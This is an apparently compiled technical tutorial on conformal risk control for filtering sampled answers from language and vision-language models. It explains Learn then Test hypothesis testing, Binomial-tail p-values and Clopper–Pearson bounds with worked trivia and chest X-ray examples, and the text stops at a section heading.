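# Conformal risk control for sampled outputs of language and vision-language models: testing filtering thresholds with Binomial-tail p-values and family-wise error control

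## Sampled answers, calibration data and the guarantee sought

Conformal risk control is a family of statistical methods for tuning a machine-learning system so that its error rate stays below a level the user picks in advance. The methods require no knowledge of the underlying model's inner workings and no assumption about the shape of the data distribution. They need only a set of examples, often a few hundred, for which someone has checked the system's output. Statisticians developed the methods mainly for classifiers and models that predict numbers. When researchers apply them to a language model, or to a vision-language model (which takes images as well as text), they usually tune a filter that keeps some of the model's several candidate answers to a question and drops the others.

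A filtering threshold that is too strict removes good answers along with bad ones, while one that is too lax leaves the user with many candidates, most of which may be wrong. A threshold may also perform well on past examples only by luck, and the statistical tests are meant to limit the chance of being misled by this.

### Why one prompt yields many answers

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

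p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens. To choose the next token, greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a customer-support example with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Sampling therefore picks a token other than the most probable one in more than a third of runs, whereas greedy decoding always picks the most probable. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 0.869, and raising T to 2 cuts it to 0.453. Each chosen token joins the context for the next step, so a different early draw can change the final answer. Other common settings restrict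 the draw to the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to p (top-p sampling). *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods for both language and vision-language models.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial model services still return varying answers at temperature zero, which in practice means greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal, drawing on the same work, trace much of this variation to batching. A server processes one user's prompt together with others', and the make-up of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic, which can reverse the order of two almost tied tokens. Users also cannot always choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. Conformal methods do not require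 a particular temperature, but they do require the answers used for tuning to come from the same random process as the answers that users later receive.

### Admissible answers, the filter and the loss

Measuring an error rate requires a rule for which answers are good enough. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, call this rule the admission function. It takes a question and a candidate answer and returns 1 if the answer is admissible and 0 if it is not. The criterion depends on the task. For the trivia dataset TriviaQA, a sampled answer must exactly match a reference answer after articles, capitalization and punctuation are removed. A news summary must score at least 0.35 on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlap with a human-written text. For chest X-ray reports, which a model writes from the image, an automatic labeller must assign the same 14 labels to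 the generated report as to a radiologist's. Humans could also judge the answers, and Quach and colleagues consider actual users the most reliable option, though often a costly one.

When a user asks a new question, no reference answer or human judge is available, so the filter must use a score that the system can compute without them, such as the probability the model assigned to the answer. The simplest filter keeps every sample whose score is at least a threshold λ. If a filter has several thresholds, λ denotes the whole tuple.

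Suppose the question is which planet in the solar system has the shortest day. The reference answer is "Jupiter", and a model draws four different answers, with scores made up for the illustration:

| Sampled answer | Score | Admissible (exact match) | Kept at λ = 0.30 | Kept at λ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 0.46 | no | yes | yes |
| Jupiter | 0.38 | yes | yes | no |
| The planet Jupiter | 0.07 | no | no | no |
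| Mercury | 0.04 | no | no | no |

The loss L(λ) on a question is 1 if the filtered output fails and 0 otherwise. Here, failure is a miss, meaning that the kept set contains no admissible answer. At λ = 0.30 the user sees "Saturn" and "Jupiter", and the loss is 0 because "Jupiter" is correct. At λ = 0.40 only "Saturn" remains, and the loss is 1. "The planet Jupiter" is also correct, but it does not match the reference word for word. Grading that is too strict in this way can make the measured loss too high but never too low, so it is conservative.

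This loss concerns the kept set as a whole. A user who receives "Saturn" and "Jupiter" has a right answer in the set but no assurance about which one it is. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the guarantee of Conformal Language Modeling, which covers an event about the output set, from the selective risk, which is the error rate among individually accepted answers. Controlling the selective risk raises its own difficulties, so the miss is the simpler case to start from.

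### The calibration set and the risk

The user cares about the risk R(λ), which is the average loss at threshold λ over all the questions the system will face. Since the loss is either 0 or 1, the risk is also the probability of failure on a random new question. For the loss above, it is the miss risk. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because most of those questions have not been asked yet. The user has to estimate it from a calibration set of n examples that are held out from training, have graded answers, and are used only to help choose λ.

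Suppose the model draws samples for each of n = 200 trivia questions and the admission function grades them, so that misses can be counted at any candidate threshold λ. If 17 questions end in a miss at λ = 0.30, the empirical risk is 17/200, or 8.5%. This is below a target risk α, the highest risk the user will accept, of 10%. But the 200 questions are one draw from the population, and another 200 from the same source might have produced 23 misses (11.5%) at the same threshold. Testing many thresholds makes this problem worse, because a search for one that meets the target favours those whose miss counts were low by chance.

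### Split conformal prediction, and why it does not carry over

Split conformal prediction is a well-known solution to a closely related problem for classifiers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains it with an image classifier that gives a probability to each of K classes, and a calibration set of about 500 fresh images with their true classes. Each calibration image receives a nonconformity score, which is high when the model and the truth disagree. Here the score is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. The user then takes the quantile q̂ of these scores at level ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / n, which for n = 500 and α = 0.1 is the 451st smallest score. For a new image, the prediction set consists of every class whose score is at most q̂. If the new image comes from the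 same distribution as the calibration images, this set contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α, a property called coverage. If no scores are tied, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which puts it between 90% and about 90.2% in the example. A bad classifier's prediction sets still have this coverage, but they are large and useless.

The recipe requires going through the classes one by one, which is impossible when the classes are all possible texts. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows up to 50,000²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁹³, continuations of 20 tokens. The set of all texts whose score is at most q̂ is well defined, but no computer could list it. Quach and colleagues point out that, in practice, a language model's possible answers can be explored only by approximate search or sampling.

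A second difficulty is that a question can have many right answers, such as "Jupiter", "it's Jupiter" and "the fifth planet from the Sun", whereas an image in the classifier example has one true class and therefore one nonconformity score. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that such equivalent forms make it intractable to define the score through the likelihood of all valid outputs. Scoring only the reference wording is a poor substitute, because a model may put nearly all its probability on correct answers and still give that wording a low probability.

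The most serious problem is that the samples may not contain a right answer. A classifier's list of classes always includes the true one, so a loose enough threshold will include it. With sampled text, even a threshold that keeps every sample fails if none of them is admissible. Some earlier adaptations of conformal prediction assumed that a right answer always appears among the samples. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* calls this assumption unrealistic, as do Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) in *SAFER*, which presents a system that samples answers to open-ended questions and then filters them. Without the assumption, some target risks are unattainable for a given model and number of samples, and a sound method needs a way to return nothing.

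Quach and colleagues avoid the first two obstacles by redefining λ. In their method, λ is a setting of the procedure that draws answers, scores them and keeps or drops each one, rather than a cut-off on the space of all texts. Any value of λ yields a finite set of answers, which the admission function can grade as 0 or 1 however the right answer is worded. The remaining task is to find a value of λ whose risk is low enough and to justify the choice.

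### The guarantee

Write λ̂ for the threshold that a procedure returns after looking at the calibration set. The guarantee sought is

P( R(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, use it to define an (α, δ)-risk-controlling prediction. The user fixes both numbers in advance. The target risk α limits how often the system may fail, and the failure probability δ limits how often the procedure may return a threshold that breaks this limit. In the trivia example, let α be 10% and δ be 5%.

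The formula contains two probabilities, one inside the other. R(λ̂) ranges over new questions: hold the threshold fixed, draw a question at random together with its reference answer and the model's random samples, and ask how likely a miss is. The outer P ranges over calibration sets. With a different 200 questions, or different samples for the same 200, the procedure might have returned a different threshold with a different true risk. As Angelopoulos and Bates explain, the risk of any fixed λ is an ordinary number, and R(λ̂) is random only because λ̂ depends on the calibration data. Quach and colleagues write out both layers in full:

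P( P( the kept set contains an admissible answer | calibration set ) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ

If 1,000 companies each collected their own 200 graded questions from the same population and ran the same procedure, on average at most 50 would deploy a threshold whose true miss risk exceeds 10%. The rest would have a threshold that misses on at most 10% of questions in the long run, or no threshold at all. A company could not tell from its calibration data alone that its threshold was unsafe. The guarantee also doesn't limit the miss risk for any particular kind of question. A system with a miss risk of 8% could fail almost every time on medieval music and hardly ever on anything else. Quach and colleagues warn that their guarantees need not hold for a given type of input.

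### The procedure in outline

Learn then Test, a four-step framework by Angelopoulos and colleagues, provides this guarantee by treating choosing a threshold as a hypothesis-testing problem.

1. Fix a finite grid Λ of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data. The grid can be as fine as 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. For the trivia example, the five values 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 will do.
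2. For each λ in the grid, state the null hypothesis that its risk is above α, and compute a p-value from the losses on the calibration set. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe.
3. Apply a multiple-testing correction, which keeps the probability of declaring even one unsafe threshold safe to at most δ. The thresholds that pass form the valid set.
4. Choose any threshold from the valid set, for instance the one that leaves the fewest answers for the user to read. If the valid set is empty, return no threshold.

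The final threshold can be chosen using the same calibration data without weakening the guarantee, because the correction covers every threshold in the valid set at once. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration* runs the procedure with exact binomial tests and the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds.

Calibration-level abstention means returning no threshold, because the data do not support any setting of the filter at the chosen α and δ. This does not violate the guarantee, since no unsafe threshold is used. In input-level abstention, the system has a valid threshold but withholds an answer to a particular question because the score falls below it.

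### Two senses of "conformal risk control"

"Conformal risk control" names both a field and one specific rule. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues bound the expected loss, provided the loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The expectation averages over the calibration set and the new example together, as coverage does in split conformal prediction, so there is no separate δ. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves an average guarantee of this kind for language models that solve reasoning problems, and contrasts it with the high-probability guarantee of Learn then Test. Other authors use the term more loosely. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters the claims that vision-language models make about images, applies it to a procedure built on Learn then Test. Below, the term covers both kinds of guarantee, except in explicit references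 to the 2022 rule.

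## Treating each threshold as a hypothesis to be tested

Learn then Test attaches a null hypothesis to every threshold λ in the grid Λ:

H(λ): R(λ) > α

In the trivia example, the hypothesis for λ = 0.30 is that the filter misses on more than 10% of all the questions the system will face. The 17 misses on 200 calibration questions are evidence about this hypothesis. The same questions are used to test 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, each of which has its own hypothesis and count of misses.

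The null hypothesis is that the threshold is unsafe, because a statistical test limits the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, and here that mistake would put an unsafe filter into use. Failing to reject a false null hypothesis discards a good threshold but does not break the guarantee. If the null hypothesis were instead that the risk is at most 10%, and the procedure kept every threshold for which this was not rejected, then every threshold would pass at the 5% level with a calibration set of one question, since even a safe filter may miss one question in ten. When the null hypothesis is that the threshold is unsafe, one question is not enough to establish that any threshold is safe, so the procedure returns none.

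### Rejecting the hypothesis means accepting the threshold

Angelopoulos and colleagues state that rejecting the hypothesis for λ means selecting λ as a setting that controls the risk. Quach and colleagues are less consistent. Their description of the calibration step correctly builds the valid set from the configurations whose hypotheses the test rejects, but their background section, and later their passage on selecting sentences, describe it as the "non-rejected" configurations. Their theorems make clear that they mean the first version, but a programmer who followed the second would deploy exactly the thresholds that lack sufficient evidence of safety.

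The slip may come from standard conformal prediction, where the direction is reversed. There the null hypothesis is that a candidate label is correct for the input, and the prediction set contains the labels for which the test does not reject this hypothesis. The literature also uses "reject" to mean throwing away a sampled answer, so below "reject" refers only to hypotheses and "discard" is used for answers.

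### Making the random draws part of the loss

Because λ is a setting of the procedure that draws the answers, the output set C(λ) for question i depends on chance as well as on the question. So does the loss Lᵢ(λ), which is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

The risk R(λ) averages this loss over questions, reference answers and the model's random draws. If a filter keeps a single draw, and the model answers a certain question correctly in 30% of draws, that question has a 70% chance of adding a miss to the count. One run per question is enough, because the hypothesis concerns the average over both questions and draws.

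In the proof by Quach and colleagues, the questions are independent draws from one population and the model samples separately for each, so at any fixed λ the losses are independent and have the same distribution. The number of misses among n questions is therefore binomial with miss probability R(λ), which makes an exact p-value possible. Answers to the same question may depend on one another in any way. Running the procedure five times on each of 200 questions does not produce 1,000 independent calibration examples, because the five losses for one question are related.

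A user can draw and grade 20 answers per question once, then reuse them to run the procedure at every λ. The losses at different thresholds are then strongly dependent, because a question the model cannot answer counts as a miss at every threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow for this by requiring a multiple-testing correction that remains valid for dependent p-values.

### The algorithm of Conformal Language Modeling

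The simplest sampling setting is the number of draws. Quach and colleagues give a toy case in which each draw is independently admissible with the same known probability p. All k draws fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the smallest k that keeps this probability at or below α is log α / log(1 − p), rounded up. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.1, this gives seven draws, which all fail with probability 0.082.

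Real questions differ in difficulty, and the formula can then be badly wrong. If the model succeeds on 60% of draws for half the questions and never for the other half, the average is still 0.3, but seven draws miss on just over 50% of questions. The algorithm of Quach and colleagues therefore lets the number of draws vary with the answers that come up. It has three thresholds, λ = (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃), and starts from an empty set:

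1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below λ₂.
3. Discard it if its similarity to any answer already in the set is above λ₁.
4. Otherwise add it to the set. If the confidence score of the whole set has reached λ₃, stop and return the set.
5. Go back to step 1, unless the model has already drawn 20 answers. In that case, return the set as it stands.

The quality score is the probability that the model gave to the answer, adjusted for length because long texts have tiny probabilities even when they are good. The adjustment divides the logarithm of the probability by ((5 + length) / 6)^0.6, with the length in tokens. Similarity is measured with ROUGE-L, the overlap measure also used to grade the news summaries. The experiments compare several rules for the confidence of the set. FIRST-K counts the answers and discards none, so it amounts to a fixed number of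 draws. MAX takes the highest quality score in the set, and SUM adds the scores up. Another rule counts draws as FIRST-K does but discards near-duplicates.

A chest X-ray from the paper's appendix shows the algorithm at work with the SUM rule. Calibration had set λ₃ to 0.000282.

| Draw | Quality score | Sum so far | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000145 | 0.0000145 | no |
| 2 | 0.0000198 | 0.0000343 | no |
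| 3 | 0.00536 | 0.00539 | yes |

The third report takes the sum past λ₃, and the algorithm stops with three reports in the set, the last of them admissible. For another patient, the sum reaches λ₃ after five reports, none of them admissible, so the loss is 1. The target risk in both cases is 70%, far looser than a hospital would want. The first case also shows a weakness in the grading, because the report graded admissible places scarring at the top of the right lung, while the radiologist mentions the tops of both lungs and the base of the left. Quach and colleagues point out that the automatic labeller does not distinguish left from right.

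With three interacting thresholds, making one stricter can prevent a miss. Suppose λ₃ is 0.45 under the SUM rule, and the model draws two wrong answers with scores 0.3 and 0.2, then a right one with score 0.4. With λ₂ = 0.1, the first two answers bring the sum to 0.5 and the algorithm stops, which is a miss. Raising λ₂ to 0.25 discards the second answer, so the algorithm continues and reaches the right one. Split conformal prediction cannot handle this, because it needs a single threshold that makes the set steadily larger or smaller. Hypothesis testing has no such requirement, because it tests each λ separately, using that λ's own count of misses. Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024) therefore remark in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* that the method, despite its name, is not conformal prediction in the strict sense.

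Once testing has produced the valid set, Quach and colleagues choose the configuration with the lowest average cost on the calibration data:

cost = 0.5 × (number of answers in the set) + 0.5 × (share of draws made after the first admissible one)

For the first X-ray, the formula gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. The second term is always below 0.5, while the first can reach 10, so the formula as written mostly favours small sets.

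### Selecting individual sentences

Even when at least one report in a set of three X-ray reports is admissible, the reader still has to work out which statements to believe. To help with this, a second calibration splits every report or summary into sentences, gives each sentence a confidence score, and highlights those that score at least a further threshold, γ. The loss is 1 if any highlighted sentence is wrong and 0 otherwise. The null hypothesis for each γ is again that the risk exceeds a target, which the user sets separately from the target for misses.

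Keeping nothing counts as a success under this loss but always as a miss under the first one. A strict enough γ can therefore bring the loss to zero with even the worst model, and a good system stands out by how many sentences it can highlight. So Quach and colleagues pick the valid γ that keeps the most sentences on average.

To keep the two calibrations separate, they calibrate γ on the sentences from all 20 draws, including those in answers that λ would discard. This pool contains every sentence the finished system could show, so the loss measured on it is never lower than the loss in use. Each guarantee fails with probability at most δ, so both hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% when δ is 5%.

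The experiments count a sentence as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with some sentence of the human reference is at least 0.4, so the guarantee covers factual accuracy only to the extent that overlap reflects it. This is a weak standard for medical text. "There is no pleural effusion" and "There is a pleural effusion" share four of their five words in the same order, for an overlap of 0.8, so a highlighted sentence could contradict the radiologist and still count as correct.

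Quach and colleagues first used the probability the original model gave each sentence as its confidence score. This score can be too low for a correct sentence that comes after an incorrect one, because the model conditions on the preceding text. Using a separate classifier let the system highlight more sentences at the same target risk. For the news task, the classifier was trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

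### Experiments on X-ray reports, news and trivia

Quach and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, with experiments on three tasks. For the X-ray reports, they trained an image encoder joined to GPT-2 small on about 176,000 images. T5-XL, with roughly 3 billion parameters, wrote the news summaries after training on that task. LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, answered the TriviaQA questions without further training, using 32 example questions and answers in the prompt. All three models are now old and weak, so the set sizes are a poor guide to what a current model would need, but the calibration guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality.

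Quach and colleagues ran 100 trials of each experiment with δ = 0.05. In each trial, they randomly split the available examples, using 10% to select and order promising configurations (a method called Pareto testing), 20% to test them and 70% to measure the results. The tests used about 1,500 examples for the news task and about 3,000 for each of the others, many times the 200 in the trivia example.

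The average loss often matched the target risk and never exceeded it, which agrees with the theory. A stronger check would show the share of trials in which the true risk exceeded the target, because that is what the guarantee limits. The curve of average losses and its one-standard-deviation band do not show this share.

The number of answers the user had to read depended on the scoring rule and the task. On TriviaQA, MAX and SUM produced sets less than half the size of those under FIRST-K, averaged over target risks that were attainable and not trivially easy. For the longer texts, FIRST-K was competitive on set size. MAX largely beat both SUM and FIRST-K at avoiding unnecessary draws. The scores can mislead in individual cases. In one news example, a summary with a score of 0.91 was inadmissible and one with a score of 0.51 was admissible. Such errors make the sets larger or reduce the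 number of valid configurations, but the guarantee still holds.

Kladny and colleagues later repeated the three tasks with smaller calibration sets of 600 examples, using Llama-2-7B for the trivia questions. They compared the method with their own, which splits the work into stages with one threshold each, so that ordinary conformal prediction can calibrate every stage. The table gives averages over 300 repetitions at a 30% target risk.

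| | Answers in the set | Answers graded per calibration example | Calibrations that returned no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Quach and colleagues | 2.0 | 6.6 | 0% |
| TriviaQA, Kladny and colleagues | 1.2 | 2.9 | 0% |
| X-ray reports, Quach and colleagues | 14.4 | 20.0 | 24% |
| X-ray reports, Kladny and colleagues | 7.4 | 4.2 | 20% |
| News summaries, Quach and colleagues | 6.7 | 20.0 | 2% |
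| News summaries, Kladny and colleagues | 3.7 | 3.5 | 6% |

The difference in grading matters most if human experts grade the answers. The rival method can stop grading a question's answers at the first admissible one, whereas replaying every configuration requires a grade for all of them. The difference in set size is harder to interpret, because the rival guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. To compare the methods, Kladny and colleagues had Learn then Test meet a combination of α and δ that implies the 30% average. At δ = 5%, the required α would be about 26%. Some of the extra answers are therefore needed to meet a stronger guarantee, but a set of 14 X-ray reports is still of little use to a doctor.

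### An application to logic programs

Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*, applied the method to a formal language instead of free text. In their task, StepGame, a story gives the relative positions of several objects ("X is to the left of K"), and the goal is to work out how two of them are related. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, translates the story into a program of facts and rules in answer-set programming, a form of logic programming, and the solver clingo computes the answer. Harder stories require the solver to chain together more relations.

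The researchers calibrated on 500 stories, either a mixture with one to five relations or only stories with a single relation. They then tested on 200 stories of each length and obtained these accuracies:

| Relations in the story | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on one to five relations | 80.0% | 72.5% | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| Calibrated on one relation | 71.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% | 50.0% |

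Without the method, a single greedy answer was correct on 45% or 42% of the one-relation stories, depending on the prompt. On stories with 15 relations, accuracy fell almost to zero with or without the method.

The admission function returns 1 if clingo can parse the program, so the calibration guarantees only that the set probably contains a program with valid syntax. It does not guarantee any of these accuracies, because a program can parse and still be wrong, as when the model translated "above N and to the right" as simply "above". A syntax check also needs no reference answer, so the system could check every draw while in use and sample until a program parses. A statistical guarantee would then add little. The method is most useful when the admission function depends on something unavailable at the time of use, such as a reference answer or a human judgment.

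The cause of the measured accuracy gains is uncertain. The baseline had one attempt per story, while the calibrated system could make several, so extra attempts alone may explain part of the improvement. Kaur and colleagues credit the mixed calibration set's better results to its diversity, but the two calibration sets also came with different prompts. Switching prompts alone changed the baseline's accuracy by 3 points on the shortest stories and by 10.5 points on some longer ones.

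A second experiment replaced ROUGE-L with a similarity measure based on a fine-tuned Llama model. Accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points with calibration on one-relation stories and by at most 1.5 points with the mixed calibration. With 200 stories per length, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. The fine-tuned model alone could solve the task with 100% accuracy, so a user who had it would hardly need the rest of the system.

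### What must be fixed before calibration

The coin-toss argument requires each hypothesis to be fixed before the calibration data are collected. Quach and colleagues therefore require that the confidence score not depend on the calibration set, and the same reasoning applies to the quality and similarity scores. For example, a score could be built from the graded answers to the 200 trivia questions, giving 1 to the right answers, 0 to the wrong ones and random numbers to everything else. At every threshold, the filter would keep a right answer to a calibration question whenever the model had drawn one, but it would keep answers to new questions at random. The misses on the 200 questions would then provide no information about R(λ).

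Training a score on part of the calibration set is a milder version of the same mistake, and using separate data avoids it. Before running the final trials, Quach and colleagues set aside 2,000 examples per task for scores that needed training and another 2,000 for comparing scores.

A user who adds a threshold to the grid after noticing few calibration misses between two grid points has tested more hypotheses than the correction allows for. Choosing a threshold simply because its calibration loss looks low has the same flaw. Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated 5,000 examples with a grid of 1,000 thresholds and a 10% risk target. Taking the largest threshold with an empirical risk below the target returned λ = 0.61, while two proper testing procedures certified none of the thresholds.

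A grid that the user fixes blindly can also be useless. Kaur and colleagues describe one with steps of 0.01 from 0 to 1 for each of three thresholds, giving 1,030,301 configurations. In the X-ray example above, all three quality scores lie below 0.01. On that grid, the procedure could only stop after the first accepted report (λ₃ = 0) or continue until the scores add up to at least 0.01, which for many patients would mean using all 20 draws. Angelopoulos and colleagues met this problem with an image score whose values all lay between 0.890 and 0.899, and rescaled it by hand. They note that users can find the right scale from the training data. The number of configurations also grows exponentially with the number of thresholds, as Kladny and colleagues stress, so making the grid finer quickly increases the computation required.

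After calibration, Kaur and colleagues fine-tuned λ on a further validation set, which is harmless as long as the final choice stays in the valid set. The threshold may even vary by question, such as being lower for long questions, if the user writes down the rule beforehand and tests the whole rule as one configuration. If the user instead picks a threshold for each new question by looking at the answers it would keep, the risk of that procedure is untested.

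The hypothesis also depends on everything else that affects the draws, including the model version, the prompt, the temperature and the limit of 20, because changing any of these changes R(λ). If only the limit is raised, the miss guarantee still holds. The set only grows as the algorithm continues, so a higher limit can turn a miss into a success but never the reverse. The sentence guarantee does not carry over, because it was calibrated only on sentences from the first 20 answers.

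## Computing a p-value from the Binomial tail

In the trivia example, the filter missed on 17 of the 200 calibration questions at λ = 0.30. If its true risk were exactly the 10% target, the expected number of misses would be 20, and about 28% of calibration sets would have 17 or fewer. Observing 17 misses is therefore weak evidence that the filter is safe.

The same calculation works for any threshold. Let k be the number of misses among n calibration questions. The Binomial-tail p-value is the probability of seeing at most k misses if the risk were exactly α:

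p(λ) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k) = Σⱼ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n questions are misses. Quach and colleagues use this p-value for both the misses and the selection of sentences. It is the probability of a count this low or lower if the risk were α, not the probability that the threshold is unsafe.

### Why the p-value is valid

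A p-value p is valid if, under the null hypothesis, the probability that p ≤ u is at most u for every u between 0 and 1. Statisticians call such a p-value super-uniform, because it is no more likely to be small than a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The null hypothesis here covers every risk above α, but the formula uses only α, so the proof has to show that the p-value is valid for all of those higher risks.

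Imagine that each calibration question comes with its own random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and that a miss occurs when this number is below the risk. At a risk of 10%, the misses are the questions with numbers below 0.10. Raising the risk to 12% keeps all of these misses and adds the questions with numbers between 0.10 and 0.12. The count can only grow, so a low count becomes less likely:

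P(Binomial(n, r) ≤ k) ≤ P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k) for every r > α

With 100 questions, for example, the probability of four or fewer misses is 2.4% at a risk of 10% and 0.5% at 12%. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026), a monograph on Learn then Test, therefore calls a risk of exactly α the least favourable case. A test that is valid at this risk is also valid at any higher risk.

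When the risk is at least α, the p-value is at most u with probability at most u. To show this, let F(k) be the probability that a Binomial(n, α) variable is at most k, so that the p-value is F evaluated at the observed number of misses. If F(0) > u, the p-value is always above u, and the probability is zero. Otherwise, let m be the largest count with F(m) ≤ u. The p-value is then at most u exactly when there are at most m misses. At a risk of α, this happens with probability F(m), which is at most u, and at a higher risk the probability is no larger.

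At a risk of α, the probability would be exactly u for a continuous measurement, but it is usually lower for a count, which takes only whole-number values. With n = 100 and α = 10%, F(4) is 0.024 and F(5) is 0.058. A test at the 5% level therefore accepts a threshold with four misses but not five, and wrongly accepts an unsafe threshold at most 2.4% of the time. The proof by Quach and colleagues treats F as exactly invertible, so it states an equality where only "at most" holds for a Binomial variable. Their result still holds because validity requires only the inequality.

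### The running example

Suppose a company has graded only 100 trivia questions and tests ten thresholds, from 0.05 (the most permissive) to 0.50 (the strictest). The target risk is still 10%.

| Threshold λ | Misses out of 100 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0019 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.0019 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 0.0078 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.024 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.024 |
| 0.35 | 6 | 0.117 |
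| 0.40 | 9 | 0.451 |
| 0.45 | 13 | 0.876 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 0.999 |

For two misses, the sum has three terms:

- no misses: 0.9¹⁰⁰ = 0.00003
- one miss: 100 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹ = 0.00030
- two misses: 4,950 × 0.1² × 0.9⁹⁸ = 0.00162

Their total, before rounding, is 0.0019.

The thresholds 0.35 and 0.40 both have miss rates below the 10% target, but their p-values are well above 0.05. A filter with a true risk of 10% would do at least as well as 0.35 in about one calibration set in nine, and at least as well as 0.40 in almost half of them. With only 100 questions, we cannot rule out that these thresholds are unsafe, but the large p-values do not show that they are. Even a filter with a true risk of 5% has only a 44% chance of producing the four or fewer misses needed for a p-value below 0.05.

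The thresholds 0.25 and 0.30 have the same p-value, but they are not separate pieces of evidence. A stricter filter keeps a subset of what a more lenient one keeps, so both thresholds miss the same four questions. Six of the ten p-values are below 0.05, but that cut-off is too high for ten tests, and the company must correct for the number of tests before it accepts any threshold.

A program should compute the p-value from the integer count of misses, not from the miss rate multiplied by n. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.29 × 100 is slightly below 29, so a Binomial function that rounds down would use 28 misses and return a p-value that is too small.

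### The same test as an upper bound on the risk

Many papers report an upper confidence bound on the risk instead of a p-value. For 0/1 losses the standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the risk r at which k misses or fewer would have probability exactly δ:

P(Binomial(n, U) ≤ k) = δ

The solution U is the bound. A risk above U would produce a count this low with probability less than δ, so the data are evidence against it. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), a paper on checkers of language models' step-by-step reasoning, states that U falls below the true error rate with probability at most δ.

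Statistical software can find U without trial and error, since it is a quantile of the Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. For k < n, it is the quantile at level 1 − δ of the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. If every question is a miss, U is 1. At δ = 5%, the running example gives:

| Misses out of 100 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
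| Upper bound on the risk | 4.7% | 6.2% | 7.6% | 8.9% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 19.9% | 27.7% |

The bound is below 10% for exactly those counts whose p-value is below 0.05. This holds for any α and δ, because the probability of k misses or fewer falls steadily as the risk rises. That probability is p(λ) at a risk of α, and δ at a risk of U. So p(λ) is below δ when α is above U, equal to δ when α equals U, and above δ when α is below U. In short:

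p(λ) ≤ δ exactly when U ≤ α

If every question is a miss, the p-value and the bound are both 1, and the threshold fails either way.

A threshold also passes when U = α, which fits the null hypothesis that its risk is strictly above α. If a threshold passes although its true risk is above α, then U is strictly below the true risk, which has probability at most δ. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021), a forerunner of Learn then Test that uses upper bounds, requires the bound to be strictly below α. The two rules differ only when U equals α exactly, which is rare.

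A more common source of disagreement is software that returns a two-sided interval, which divides the allowed error equally between the two ends. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) gives the formulas. With four misses, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 9.9%, compared with 8.9% for the one-sided bound. Comparing the two-sided limit with α therefore means testing at 2.5%, which is safe but discards some thresholds that a 5% test would accept.

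The bound shows how large the risk could plausibly be, which many readers find easier to interpret than a p-value. The p-value is more convenient for multiple testing, where the level at which a threshold must pass can change during the procedure.

### Looser bounds, and losses between 0 and 1

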